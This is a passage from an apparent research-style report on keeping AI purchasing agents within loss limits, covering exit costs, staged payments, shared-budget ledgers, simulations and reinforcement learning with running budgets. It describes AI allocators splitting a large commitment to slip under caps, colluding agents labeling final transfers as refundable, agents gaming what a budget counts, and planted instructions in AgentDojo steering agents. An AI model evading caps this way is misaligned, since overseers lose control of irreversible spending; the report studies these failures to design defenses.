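One reason is that cancellation periods expire. Suppose the allocator orders twelve components at $50,000 each, one every ten days, and can cancel any order free of charge for 25 days. Each order's residual loss is zero when it is placed. By the day of the twelfth order, only the last three can still be cancelled, and the company has irreversibly committed $450,000. A ledger that calculates each order's residual loss only on the day of purchase would record no irreversible spending. To catch this, the software has to recalculate the loss when the cancellation deadline arrives and treat letting the deadline pass as a decision to spend.

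Cancellation deadlines also fall in the wrong order, because the company has to undo its newest step first, but the oldest step's cancellation period usually ends first. It is also hard to add time to a formal model of reversibility. If the state that the agent must restore includes the date, no action is reversible.

Many reversals also restore the earlier position only approximately. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates actions that have an exact inverse from "compensable" ones, where the agent can only make amends and the result is acceptable but different. Examples include sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. A supplier may not mind one corrected order, but after twelve it might start asking for payment in advance. The paper measures how easily an agent can adapt to a change of plan as the share of its tools that either change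 nothing or have exact inverses. The facility could score well on that measure because it counts each tool separately.

Sometimes the information needed to reverse an action is lost. Canonaco and colleagues note that if an action overwrites something without first checking what was there, different starting states can end up looking the same, so no single procedure can restore them all. An agent that replaces a delivery address without saving the old one has this problem. In their tests, 693 of the 1,871 actions failed for this reason.

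Finally, other people start to rely on the new arrangement. The landlord lets the old warehouse to someone else, and a supplier buys vans for the new route. The company cannot reverse their decisions itself, so it has to pay or persuade them to do so. Railways face a similar difficulty. According to an EH.net article on path dependence, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it, so a railway that changed back alone would lose its connections. Chisik (1998) finds the same effect useful in trade agreements. As countries specialize and build capacity for a particular partner, breaking the agreement costs them more, so they can keep to lower tariffs than at the start.

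Connections between steps can raise the exit cost quickly. Suppose that each step costs $4,000 to undo by itself, and that every pair of steps adds $8,400 of rework because undoing one disturbs the other. Six steps form 15 pairs, so the exit cost is 6 × $4,000 + 15 × $8,400, or $150,000. Twelve steps form 66 pairs, so the exit cost is 12 × $4,000 + 66 × $8,400, or about $602,000, which is about four times the cost after six steps.

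Overseers could charge each step for the exit cost it adds. These charges telescope, as the charges on exposure do, so they add up to the final exit cost however the allocator divides the work. But someone has to estimate the exit cost at every step, and the estimate depends on other people's actions as well as the company's own records. Researchers have trained agents to learn such estimates (see the section on reinforcement learning).

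### When finishing becomes the right decision

As with the half-built facility, early payments can make it sensible to finish a project that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose a project costs 100, paid in ten installments of 10, and is worth 80 if finished and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who sees the whole project at the start would reject it because it would lose 20.

Now suppose the allocator makes three payments, totaling 30, before anyone reviews the project. The remaining cost is 70 and the finished project is still worth 80, so finishing is better than stopping by 10. The reviewer rightly ignores the 30 already spent, since it can't be recovered, and approves the rest. The company ends up paying 100 for a project worth 80, a loss of 20 that the original review would have prevented.

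| Payments made | Value of finishing, minus remaining cost | Recovered by stopping, if nothing is refundable | Recovered by stopping, if half is refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 25 |

With no refunds, stopping and finishing the project are equally good after the second payment, and finishing is better from the third payment on. If the company can recover half of what it has paid, the two options aren't equally good until after the fourth payment, and the reviewer can still stop the project after the third.

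In general, let *C* be the full cost, *V* the value when finished, *P* the amount paid so far and *r* the fraction of it that the company can recover. Finishing is better when *V* − (*C* − *P*) > *rP*, which rearranges to

(1 − *r*)*P* > *C* − *V*.

The left side is the company's exposure, and the right side is the project's *shortfall*, the amount by which its cost exceeds its value. Finishing is therefore the right decision once exposure passes the shortfall, which is 20 in this example. If 80 percent of every payment were recoverable, stopping would be the better choice until the tenth payment, when exposure would reach 20.

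If overseers review a project only once its running total of exposure reaches 30, they will by then have good reason to approve it. A threshold below 20 would give them a real decision, but they can't set the right threshold without knowing the shortfall, which nobody has worked out before the first review. So they need to review the full cost and the finished value before the first irreversible payment. Later reviews can check whether those figures have changed, but cannot replace that first decision.

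The $600,000 facility works the same way. If it is worth $480,000 to the company, the shortfall is $120,000, and the third $50,000 payment raises exposure above that, to $150,000. Weekly reviews under the rolling cap described earlier would catch the project in time, because exposure could not yet exceed $100,000. If the facility is worth $560,000, the shortfall is only $40,000, and the first payment already exceeds it.

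A small shortfall commits the company sooner but also costs it less. If the estimates are right, a sensible reviewer never loses more than the shortfall, because stopping before the turning point loses less than that and finishing after it limits the loss to that amount. The danger is greater when the estimates keep changing. Suppose the builder reports after every payment that the remaining cost is still 70. The reviewer compares 70 with 80 each time and approves another payment of 10, so total spending grows without limit. An allocator that supplies its own estimates could produce the same sequence, so the overseers should keep the original estimate and check how often it has been revised. Reviewers who let past spending sway them may approve even sooner, as the section on public projects discusses using escalation studies and the Tellico Dam.

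The same reasoning applies to the rented facility, with exit cost in place of exposure. Suppose the old warehouse arrangement was worth $120,000 more to the company than the new one. In the calculation with pairs of steps, the exit cost rises from $104,000 after five steps to $150,000 after six, so going back stops being worthwhile at the sixth step. The ledger then shows only $24,000. Even a $50,000 cap on how much each step can add to the exit cost would come too late, because the seventh step is the first to exceed it.

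### Lock-in without a planner

A commitment can become too expensive to leave without anyone planning it. The economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes a market in which people choose between two technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events early on can lock the market into one of them, even if the other is better.

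*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes adoption as a random walk. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to naturally prefer technology A or technology B. An adopter's payoff from a technology is a fixed amount for personal taste plus a benefit for each earlier adopter of the same technology. Each adopter chooses the technology with the higher payoff at that moment.

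Suppose each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its payoff. People who prefer A give up 1.5 if they take B, and people who prefer B give up 2.5 if they take A. At first everyone follows personal taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. Once A leads by three, even a person who prefers B does better with A, gaining 3 from its lead and losing only 2.5 in taste. From then on everyone chooses A. The market locks into B in the same way when B leads by two.

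In this example A wins two times in five, and on average the first six arrivals determine what everyone after them chooses. Yet B would be better for the population as a whole, because a market that uses only B gives each pair of adopters, one of each type, a total benefit 1 higher than a market that uses only A. A subsidy could still correct the mistake early on. When A leads by three, slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose it, but when A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 97.5.

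The result depends on the benefit from earlier adopters continuing to grow. If that benefit is absent, or if a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, the market tends toward an even split. The basic model also assumes that nobody chooses for the whole group or compensates people for switching. Foresight doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, and Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make it worse.

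A group of purchasing agents, each choosing software for its own department, fits these assumptions fairly well. A single allocator fits them only if it picks the best next step each time without comparing whole plans. Each supplier it connects to the new ordering system then makes that system the better choice for the next supplier, and the cost of leaving rises even though every choice was correct when the allocator made it.

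Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that dependence on the past is common and usually does not show that anything went wrong. They distinguish three cases. An early choice may last for decades and still be as good as any other. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. Or it may be a mistake people could have recognized and avoided by some feasible arrangement. They count only the last case as a real market error, and they argue that such cases are hard to establish. When a bad choice is costing people money, they have a reason to look for better arrangements, and if switching costs more than it gains, keeping the original choice is efficient.

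Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known examples of inferior technologies that won, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video format, both of which the restatement of Arthur's model cites. They reject the claim that VHS was notably inferior to its rival Beta, and call the keyboard case "highly problematic". The evidence that large markets lock into inferior technologies is therefore weaker than the model might suggest.

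Their objection is weaker in the case of a capped allocator. When the allocator splits the $600,000 facility into twelve payments, the overseers could have recognized the mistake from information available at the start, and the allocator could have avoided it by asking them. The objection still sets a useful standard for other cases. A high exit cost alone doesn't show that an allocator evaded its cap, since the company may have chosen well or been unlucky. Showing evasion also requires evidence that a better choice was available and that the overseers could have known about it at the time.

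### The value of keeping a choice open

An irreversible step can harm a company even if nothing it knows now would make it want to reverse the step, because it loses the chance to act on what it learns later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If development is permanent and people will learn more about the land's value, even a planner who doesn't mind risk should require more than a positive expected gain before building. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They compared an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to buy something. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing.

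Suppose the $600,000 facility is equally likely to be worth $900,000 or $400,000, and the company will learn which in a year. Its expected value is $650,000, so buying now gains $50,000 on average. If the company waits, it buys only in the good case and gains $300,000 half the time, an average of $150,000. Leaving aside interest and the lost year of use, buying now gives up *option value* of $100,000. With a full refund, waiting would have no advantage, because the company could buy now and return the facility if it turned out to be worth $400,000.

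Option value helps to price steps that involve no spending, such as letting the old warehouse lease run out, which may leave the company unable to wait. The estimate requires probabilities and a date by which the company will know more, and overseers may have neither. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if another buyer takes the only suitable site.

### When paying in stages is prudent

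Option value also provides the best argument for spending in stages. Take the project that costs 100 in ten payments of 10 and is worth 80, but suppose that 80 is only an average. The project will be worth either 160 or nothing, with equal probability, and the first payment covers a survey that shows which. As a single commitment it still loses 20 on average. In stages, the company pays 10 for the survey, stops if the news is bad, and otherwise pays another 90 for something worth 160. The expected result is

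−10 + ½ × (160 − 90) = 25.

A reviewer who refused the first payment because the whole project fails review would lose an opportunity worth 25. Requiring approval of the entire sum at the start would also force the overseers to decide when they know least. Many research projects and new products are like this, and a company that funded only those whose full cost was justified at the start would turn down good ones.

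The timing of the information matters. If the company learns the answer only after *k* payments, the expected result is

−10*k* + ½ × (160 − (100 − 10*k*)) = 30 − 5*k*.

It falls to zero at the sixth payment and is −5 at the seventh. The company must also be free to act on bad news. If the company were charged 50 for stopping after the survey, it would pay that half the time, and the expected gain of 25 would disappear.

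Another honest purpose of staging is to protect parties who can't fully trust each other. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), Lockwood and Thomas study two parties who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Cooperation makes the party providing it worse off and benefits the other. If one party stops cooperating, the other can only refuse to give more. A party that cooperated fully at once would have nothing left to withhold, so cooperation has to grow gradually.

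One of their applications is a public project with two contributors. Suppose each dollar contributed is worth 75 cents to each of them, so a contribution benefits the pair but loses money for whoever pays. Suppose also that they value a dollar in the next period at two-thirds of a dollar now. A contributor who puts in $100 gets back $75 and loses $25. If the partner then contributes $50 in the next period, the first contributor receives a benefit of $37.50, worth $25 today, which just covers the loss. Each can therefore contribute half of their share, then a quarter, then an eighth, approaching the full amount without ever reaching it. If they valued a dollar in the next period at a third of a dollar now or less, neither would contribute anything.

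In the completion problem, a single allocator finds the last payment the easiest to justify when most of the value comes at the end. The model gives a different result for two parties. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, a large extra benefit arrives only on completion, and the parties never complete the project however patient they are, because whoever is due to make the final contribution has no later cooperation to lose by holding back. If earlier steps can be partly reversed, each party can punish the other by withdrawing, which helps them cooperate, and sufficiently patient parties can even cooperate fully from the start.

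A company that pays its builder in parts as the work arrives is protecting itself in much the same way.

### A test that separates staging from splitting

The size and number of payments can't distinguish legitimate staging from a split commitment, so overseers should value the whole plan as it stood before the first step, counting the right to stop only where they would really use it. Paying in stages is legitimate if the plan was worth starting. If it wasn't, and became worth finishing only because of steps the allocator had already taken, the allocator has split the commitment.

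The project with a certain value of 80 fails this test. Starting it always loses money, and the right to stop doesn't help because no stage brings information that could make the project worthwhile. The project worth either 160 or nothing passes if the survey comes first, but fails if the answer comes after the seventh payment. The test also applies to steps without payments, if the overseers count the cost of going back. It doesn't depend on whether the allocator meant to evade the cap.

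To use the test, the overseers need a plan that lists the full cost, what each stage should reveal, and which results would lead them to stop. They also need to check that stopping would still be better at that point, after counting refunds, cancellation charges and the cost of restoring the old arrangement. If the allocator's score rewards completion, someone else should judge the results, because the allocator would otherwise treat almost any survey as a reason to continue.

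An allocator could still present routine payments as stages by claiming that each will bring useful information. Overseers can check such claims against its record. Suppose it says that each of ten separate projects has an even chance of stopping after the first stage, and none of them stops. If its estimates were right, the probability of that would be about one in a thousand. The record wouldn't show which projects the allocator had split, but the overseers would have good reason to distrust its estimates and to require approval of the full amount next time.

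## Simulated purchasing agents under separate caps and a shared budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler compared separate caps with a shared running total by simulating their running example of fifty purchasing agents, with 300 runs of each setup. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 in a single call to the purchasing software, and the owner will tolerate $250,000 of irreversible loss in total. The agents follow fixed scripts, making routine purchases until a price signal reaches all of them and sets off a burst of buying.

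### Reserving before the order goes out

Every order must pass through a trusted program that keeps the shared total in a ledger. Suppose an agent wants to buy $50,000 of goods. The program first calculates the residual loss. At the 52 percent charge from the paper's worked example, this order uses $26,000 of the budget. The program then checks the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the owner, and refuses the order if any of them has less than $26,000 left. Otherwise, it reserves $26,000 in each account before sending the order to the supplier. When the supplier accepts, the program confirms the charge. If the order falls through, it releases the $26,000 in each account.

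Reserving funds first keeps simultaneous orders from being approved against the same balance. Nine orders take $234,000 out of a $250,000 budget, and the program refuses the tenth even though it is within that agent's own cap. Patrick O'Neil described this technique for databases in 1986 as the escrow method. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a design for holding AI agents to their commitments, uses the same method. It also records each action in a ledger before performing it, so that a crash can't leave a payment out of the accounts.

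A reservation covers only the amount that the program checked. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that must refer any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software checks an account at $210,000 and passes it. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but nothing repeats the check. A spending ledger would have the same gap if an agent could enlarge an order after reserving for it, so the program has to reserve the difference before the larger order goes out.

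### Fifty agents and a thousand

With only separate caps, the fifty agents lost $600,000, which was 2.4 times what the owner would tolerate. That is close to a rough estimate of $625,000, a quarter of the $2.5 million total for fifty orders of $50,000. With a thousand agents, the loss reached $12 million, or 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run where the charges were correct.

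With separate caps, the loss should grow in proportion to the size of the fleet. The fleet was twenty times larger and so was the loss, so the 48 is not very surprising, and a fleet of two thousand would presumably have given a figure near 96. The more useful result is that the ledger kept the fleet within the shared budget when orders arrived together and the amount recovered from each one varied.

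In the splitting test, the ledger let through $459,000 of the $1.5 million transfer, however finely the attacker divided it. That total is above $250,000 presumably because the ledger charges for likely loss rather than face value. At a charge of 52 percent of face value, $459,000 of transfers would use about $239,000 of budget. But if none of that money came back, the owner would lose all $459,000, so the protection depends on the ledger charging the right amount for a transfer.

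### Why a circuit breaker acts too late

A circuit breaker adds up the losses that have already appeared and stops all buying when they reach the tolerance, so nobody has to price anything in advance. In the simulation, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, or $550,000, when news of each loss arrived fifty ticks late (a tick is one step of simulated time). Agents kept buying during the delay, and stopping them afterwards did not undo those purchases.

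Outside a simulation the delay could be much longer. A company may not find out that it can't resell a machine until it tries to, perhaps a year after buying it. Faster reporting helps, but even an immediate report of each loss would reach the breaker after the purchase, too late to block the order that crossed the limit.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways in which losses can exceed the tolerance despite the ledger.

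| Setup | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges, budget equal to the tolerance | None |
| Correct charges, budget twice the tolerance | 33% |
| Charges half as large as they should be | 32% |
| Final transfers declared as refundable | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the burst | 59% |
| The same fall, with charges raised after five ticks | 39% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, so those two results are close. At the prices in the worked example, a budget of $250,000 allows about $480,000 of purchases, which lose $120,000 on average, so the high charge leaves a wide margin. A budget of $500,000 allows about $960,000 of purchases, and their average loss of $240,000 is so close to the tolerance that ordinary bad luck takes many runs over it. In the simulations, the risk began to rise once the budget passed one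 and a half times the tolerance.

Overcharging is also a problem. At four times the correct charge, the ledger let through only 5 percent of the value that agents proposed to spend. But overseers would soon notice that purchasing had almost stopped, whereas a ledger that undercharges looks normal until losses occur. The paper therefore recommends setting uncertain charges too high, which seems right for a company that can tolerate delays to some purchases.

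In the test of misdeclared types, colluding agents got $1.0 million through by labeling final transfers as refundable. Software can check some claims against the transaction. *TrustBound* (2026), a payment ledger for AI agents, stops an agent from lying about the price by taking the facts it needs from the authenticated checkout. For example, it rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with separate details giving a price of $1. This would not show whether a seller will pay promised refunds, so someone still has to check that before classing the purchase as refundable.

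### Losses that arrive together

A charge that is accurate for one purchase can be too low for fifty. If all the agents buy the same component and the company then tries to resell the surplus, the first few lots might sell for three quarters of their purchase price, but the rest would compete with one another and sell for less. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler modeled this as a fall in recovery from 75 to 25 percent. At the lower rate, the company would lose $360,000 on $480,000 of purchases, but the ledger would still show charges of no more than $250,000.

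Raising the charges once recovery starts to fall worked only when the fall was detected almost immediately. In a burst of fifty ticks, a detector that took five ticks left losses above the tolerance in 39 percent of runs, and one that took ten was no better than none. By then, the agents seem to have already made most of the damaging purchases.

Even without a shared shock, adding up separate percentiles can understate the risk. Suppose a $50,000 purchase has a 4 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger deducts nothing from the budget. For two such purchases with independent risks, the chance of at least one failure is 7.8 percent, and the 95th-percentile loss for the pair is $50,000. Because the ledger assesses each purchase separately, an allocator could make any number of them without using any budget.

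The paper acknowledges this weakness and mentions *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, which avoids it. Expected shortfall is $40,000 for one of these purchases and about $51,600 for the pair. Adding the separate charges gives $80,000, which overstates the pair's risk, so any error is on the safe side. But someone would still have to estimate how bad the worst cases are, and a shock that changed the recovery rate for every purchase would make those estimates wrong as well.

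Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simply adding up charges suitable for the setting Sahoo had in mind, where actions are few and people supervise them closely. But their own ledger also sets each charge separately and adds them up, and they describe pricing that accounts for connections between purchases as the main unsolved problem.

An analysis of 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks for language-model agents examined whether agents act together. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, separate runs of the same task chose the same external actions, such as refunds, far more often than chance would explain. In AgentDojo, researchers plant malicious instructions in material that agents read. On average, a planted instruction produced the same external action in 84 percent of the runs where agents encountered it, and the rate was at least 48 percent for every instruction.

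These records support the idea that a shared signal can set off a burst, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the losses. Most benchmark tasks have a right answer, so capable agents should agree on what to do, and the records contain no resale prices. They also don't show agents splitting purchases to stay under a cap.

### Budgets that renew

The simulation also confirmed that a buyer can get around a periodic budget by spreading purchases over time. When the budget reset at the start of each of three windows, 72 percent of a purchasing campaign spread across them got through. A single ledger for the whole span, with a budget of one and a half times the tolerance, either stopped business altogether or made no difference, which suggests that no single budget figure works for a long period. The simulation did not include renewals that depend on someone reviewing the accumulated total.

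### What the limit costs ordinary business

With a budget equal to the tolerance, all of the routine purchases before the burst went through, but only 14 percent of the burst did. With half that budget, 93 percent of the routine purchases still went through. But the ledger approves orders in a burst on a first-come, first-served basis, whether or not they are good ones. If the price signal marks a real bargain, the company loses most of the benefit.

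The greater harm comes afterwards, while routine purchases wait for the next window. In one test, a rogue workflow took so much of the shared budget that a legitimate one completed only 48 percent of its business. Limiting each workflow to 60 percent of the budget raised that to 89 percent. In another test, capping each agent at 5 percent of the budget cut the amount the attacker moved from $459,000 to $200,000. Forty colluding agents at 5 percent each could in principle claim twice the budget, but the owner's account still limited their combined spending to the total budget.

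A company can also let someone approve extra purchases after the budget runs out. With up to fifty approvals per window, business after the burst recovered to 93 percent of its normal level. The approvals added $75,000 of exposure, but the overseers could find it in the records. The paper warns against unlimited approvals, since agents or attackers would then target the person who gives them.

Pricing by residual loss also recovers some of the lost business. When refundable and final purchases were mixed, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on face value and 1.7 times as much as the best pooled cap tested. The advantage over simpler caps shrank to 1.2 times as the kinds of purchase became more alike, so a company that buys only nonrefundable goods would gain little from the extra work of pricing.

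To give people more warning, Sahoo's proposed military framework alerts a commander when less than 30 percent of an agent's budget remains. If control deteriorates far enough, it restricts agents to reversible actions. A company could apply the same restriction when the budget runs out, so that its agents could still prepare drafts and make refundable bookings. It would then have to monitor the combined effect of those reversible steps, as the rented facility shows.

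A running budget can do harm in some settings. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent carrying out tasks of twenty steps each. Software decided whether to let each step run or send it for checking, a trial run or human approval. Seriously harmful errors occurred in 7.02 percent of tasks without a running budget and 11.82 percent with one. Once the budget was full, the software sent even low-risk steps for checking. Because the comparison held the amount of computation used for checks constant, dangerous steps earlier in the task got less checking.

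This does not contradict the purchasing study, because a full budget in Zhang's simulation triggered extra checks instead of a refusal, and the effectiveness of those checks was assumed. It does suggest that overseers should use a running total to decide when spending stops, and the damage each purchase could do to decide which ones to review. The simulation also provides another example of charges that were too low. On 54 percent of the steps that ran without a check, the charge was lower than the true expected harm, mainly because the software charged its best estimate with no margin for error.

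### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not simulate refunds, or the full sequence of reserving, confirming and canceling. In practice, a supplier's reply may never arrive. Releasing the reservation after a while would keep lost messages from tying up the budget, and would stop an attacker from blocking other agents by reserving all of it. But *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how releasing reservations this way can lead to overspending.

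In one example, a budget of two payments is split evenly between two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software treats A as having failed and returns its allocation to the budget. B uses that allocation for a second payment, and then A's original payment completes. Three payments have gone out on a budget of two, although the software never allocated more than two at once.

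Zhu and Wang keep the amount charged until there is authenticated proof of what happened. If the payment went through, the charge becomes permanent. If it provably did not, the reservation returns to the budget. If nobody can find out, the system writes off that part of the budget for good. Every unit is always in exactly one of six states, so that

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

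The money for an uncertain payment stays in quarantine, where no other agent can spend it. *TrustBound* takes a similar approach. If an agent has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 travel budget, ending the allowance does not release the $300, because the agent may already have spent it.

These rules close the gap by making some of the budget unavailable, possibly for a long time. Zhu and Wang also prove that if parts of the system lose contact, a shared unit can't remain spendable in all of them without a risk of overspending. A company that wants two offices to keep buying while disconnected has to divide the budget between them beforehand. Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with formal models and small programs that they deliberately crashed. They didn't use live AI models or real payments.

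Delaying irreversible steps would leave fewer payments in doubt. *Atomix* (2026), an earlier system from Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's group, separates running a tool from making its effects final. In a travel booking, the flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the confirmation email can't be unsent. Software that delays the email until the booking is settled avoids confirming a trip that falls through. *Atomix* controls when each effect becomes final but keeps no running total of spending, so a company would still need a budget.

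### From scripted agents to live ones

The purchasing study is a single preprint, and there appears to be no published replication. Its authors chose both the agents' behavior and the losses that the ledger had to price. They say that this makes the safety results optimistic, because a real company would have to estimate its prices from data, and that leaving out refunds exaggerates the burden on ordinary business. The study is good evidence that the accounting works when the prices are right, and of how it fails when they are wrong. It can't show whether a real allocator would split a purchase, because the simulated attacker was scripted to do so.

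The closest test with live models limited shared commands instead of money. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three language-model agents a task with a limit of 20 command runs per team. All five ordinary teams exceeded it, using between 57 and 72 runs. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still exceeded the limit. When software blocked any command after the twentieth, no team exceeded the limit. The average score for partial progress was slightly higher than without enforcement.

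Five runs per setup is a small sample, and the agents had little reason to disguise their actions. Still, the large difference between showing a limit and enforcing it supports keeping the ledger outside the agents. In an earlier round, the guard failed because it counted entries in an internal record that the task already limited, while the teams issued up to 67 commands against the limit of 20. A purchasing ledger that counted invoices but missed signed contracts would fail in the same way.

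Heng also tried fixed quotas, with 14 commands for the agent doing the work and 6 for the one checking it. The quotas added up to the total of 20, so no team exceeded it. Separate caps can therefore protect a shared limit if they add up to no more than that limit. For the fifty purchasing agents, that would mean a budget of $5,000 each. At a charge of 52 percent, each agent could place an order of up to about $9,600, and none could make a $50,000 purchase even if the other forty-nine bought nothing.

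## Reinforcement-learning experiments with running budgets and lookahead

The buyers in Mohammadi's simulation followed scripts, whereas an agent that learns by *reinforcement learning* works out its own behavior by trial and error. It receives a reward after each action and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more total reward. If twelve small payments earn more reward than any permitted alternative, the agent may learn to make them. Researchers have tested both cumulative accounting and lookahead on learning agents, though mostly with pendulums, small robots and puzzles rather than money.

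### Limits on average cost

The standard model of a learning agent with a budget is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes the current state of its environment, acts, and receives both a reward and a cost. It tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping total cost within a limit *d*. If *l*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, the usual constraint is

E[*l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₙ] ≤ *d*,

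where E means the average over many runs. If the cost is irreversible spending, the sum is exposure, so this is a form of cumulative accounting.

But a limit on average spending still lets a single run exceed it. Suppose the limit is $150,000 per run, and each run is a year of purchasing at one of the company's branches. An allocator that buys the $600,000 facility in one run out of four, and commits nothing in the other three, averages exactly $150,000, so it satisfies the constraint even though one branch has spent four times the limit. The allocator can always pick the branch where the facility scores best.

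In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) tested agents that balanced a double pendulum under a limit on average cost. The agents learned to favor the task from some starting positions and low cost from others. Their average cost met the limit, but costs varied widely from run to run.

Many versions of the model also discount later costs, which makes the mathematics easier but rewards splitting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the facility counts as 12 units if the allocator buys it at once, but in twelve payments it counts as only

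1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 7.2.

Even an endless series of one-unit payments would never count as more than 10 units. A limit on irreversible spending should therefore use a discount factor of 1, as Sootla and colleagues did for their own method.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Their method adds the remaining budget, *z*, to what the agent observes. It starts at *d* and falls by the cost of each action:

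*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *l*ₜ.

While *z* is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once *z* is negative, it receives a heavy penalty at every step instead. In theory this penalty is infinite, so any chance of overspending would make the agent's average score infinitely bad. A policy with a finite average score must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1.

The agent needs to observe *z* because the right action depends on it. A branch might have the same stock and orders in two runs, after spending $50,000 in one and $150,000 in the other. A policy based only on stock and orders has to treat the two cases alike. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but hid *z* in the double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and performed worse. Hiding *z* mattered much less with a single pendulum, where every run began in nearly the same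 position and used up the budget in much the same way.

The method changes the environment, not the learning algorithm, so the researchers could add it to several existing algorithms. In one task, a robot arm had a cost budget of 10 per run. During training, CPO, an algorithm that limits average cost, averaged 9.95, just inside the budget. But at least a tenth of its runs cost 11.69 or more, and the worst hundredth cost at least 13.18. With the remaining-budget method, runs averaged 4.51, and 99 percent cost 9.12 or less. The two task scores differed by less than 1 percent.

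A small robot that had to reach a goal near an unsafe area had a budget of 20. One algorithm with a limit on average use met it, averaging 19.21, but at least one run in ten used 52 or more. With the remaining-budget method, average use was 0.19 and the 99th percentile was zero, while the average task score fell from 2.96 to 2.77. Since at least 99 percent of runs used none of the budget, the few that used any probably averaged 19 or more, and the researchers report that a few runs in this environment exceeded the limit.

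These exceptions are possible because a computer can't use an infinite penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced overspending in the double-pendulum task, but at 10,000 and above the number of bad runs rose again, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems. An agent may also exceed the budget if the reward for doing so outweighs a finite penalty. So a company would still need software that blocks payments over the limit, and the training would mainly help the allocator plan its spending before it reaches the limit. The company would also have to train the allocator in simulation, since the method does not prevent overspending during training.

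A company could change the budget without retraining the agent. Agents trained with a budget of 60 also worked with budgets of 40 and 80, though with some overspending. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more reliably. The budget still resets with each run, so a month-long run has a monthly cap. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to agents that run indefinitely, as an allocator might.

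### Training language agents to ration a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, applied the idea to language models. At every turn, the agent reads its total and remaining budget in ordinary text. The researchers trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by writing code. They trained separate agents for budgets on text generated, calls to other software, and steps taken. They also tested a text-based gridworld, a simple environment in which the agent moves between squares.

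The untrained models struggled to finish tasks within budget even though they could see how much remained. Training with penalties for overspending made them substantially better at finishing within budget and at keeping to the limit when nothing enforced it. This training also worked better than displaying the budget but rewarding only task success, and the improvement carried over to budgets the models had not seen in training. These results fit Heng's finding that showing agents a running count reduced overspending but did not eliminate it, and they suggest that an agent also needs a reason to act on the count.

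A fixed reward of −1 for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, but it leaves an agent already one unit over budget with no reason to avoid going a hundred over. A penalty that grew smoothly with the overspend most often gave the highest success within budget. Another objective penalized both how often agents exceeded a given budget and by how much. On average across budgets, it came closest to the best method.

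Lamb and colleagues also point out that if a limit applies to all budgets pooled, an agent can exceed the tight ones and make up for it by underspending on the generous ones. Some of their objectives therefore track overspending separately for each budget. This only partly solves the averaging problem, because an agent could still exceed a given budget on some runs and not on others.

The experiment budgeted computing and did not test irreversible purchases, but the way it measured use shows how training could encourage evasion. Under the step budget, a turn counts as one unit however much code it contains, so an agent can do better by packing more work into each turn, which is the reverse of splitting. Training an allocator to stay within a measured budget would likewise reward actions the budget doesn't count, such as letting a lease lapse.

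### Measuring what an action rules out

A running budget can only add up recorded costs, which were $48,000 for the rented facility. Lookahead measures how an action changes what the agent could do later, whether or not any money has been spent.

One such measure is *relative reachability*, which *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* introduced. It starts with the reachability of one state *y* from another state *x*, which is

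R(*x*; *y*) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ,

where *N* is the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y* and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty compares the agent's current state *s* with a baseline state *s*′:

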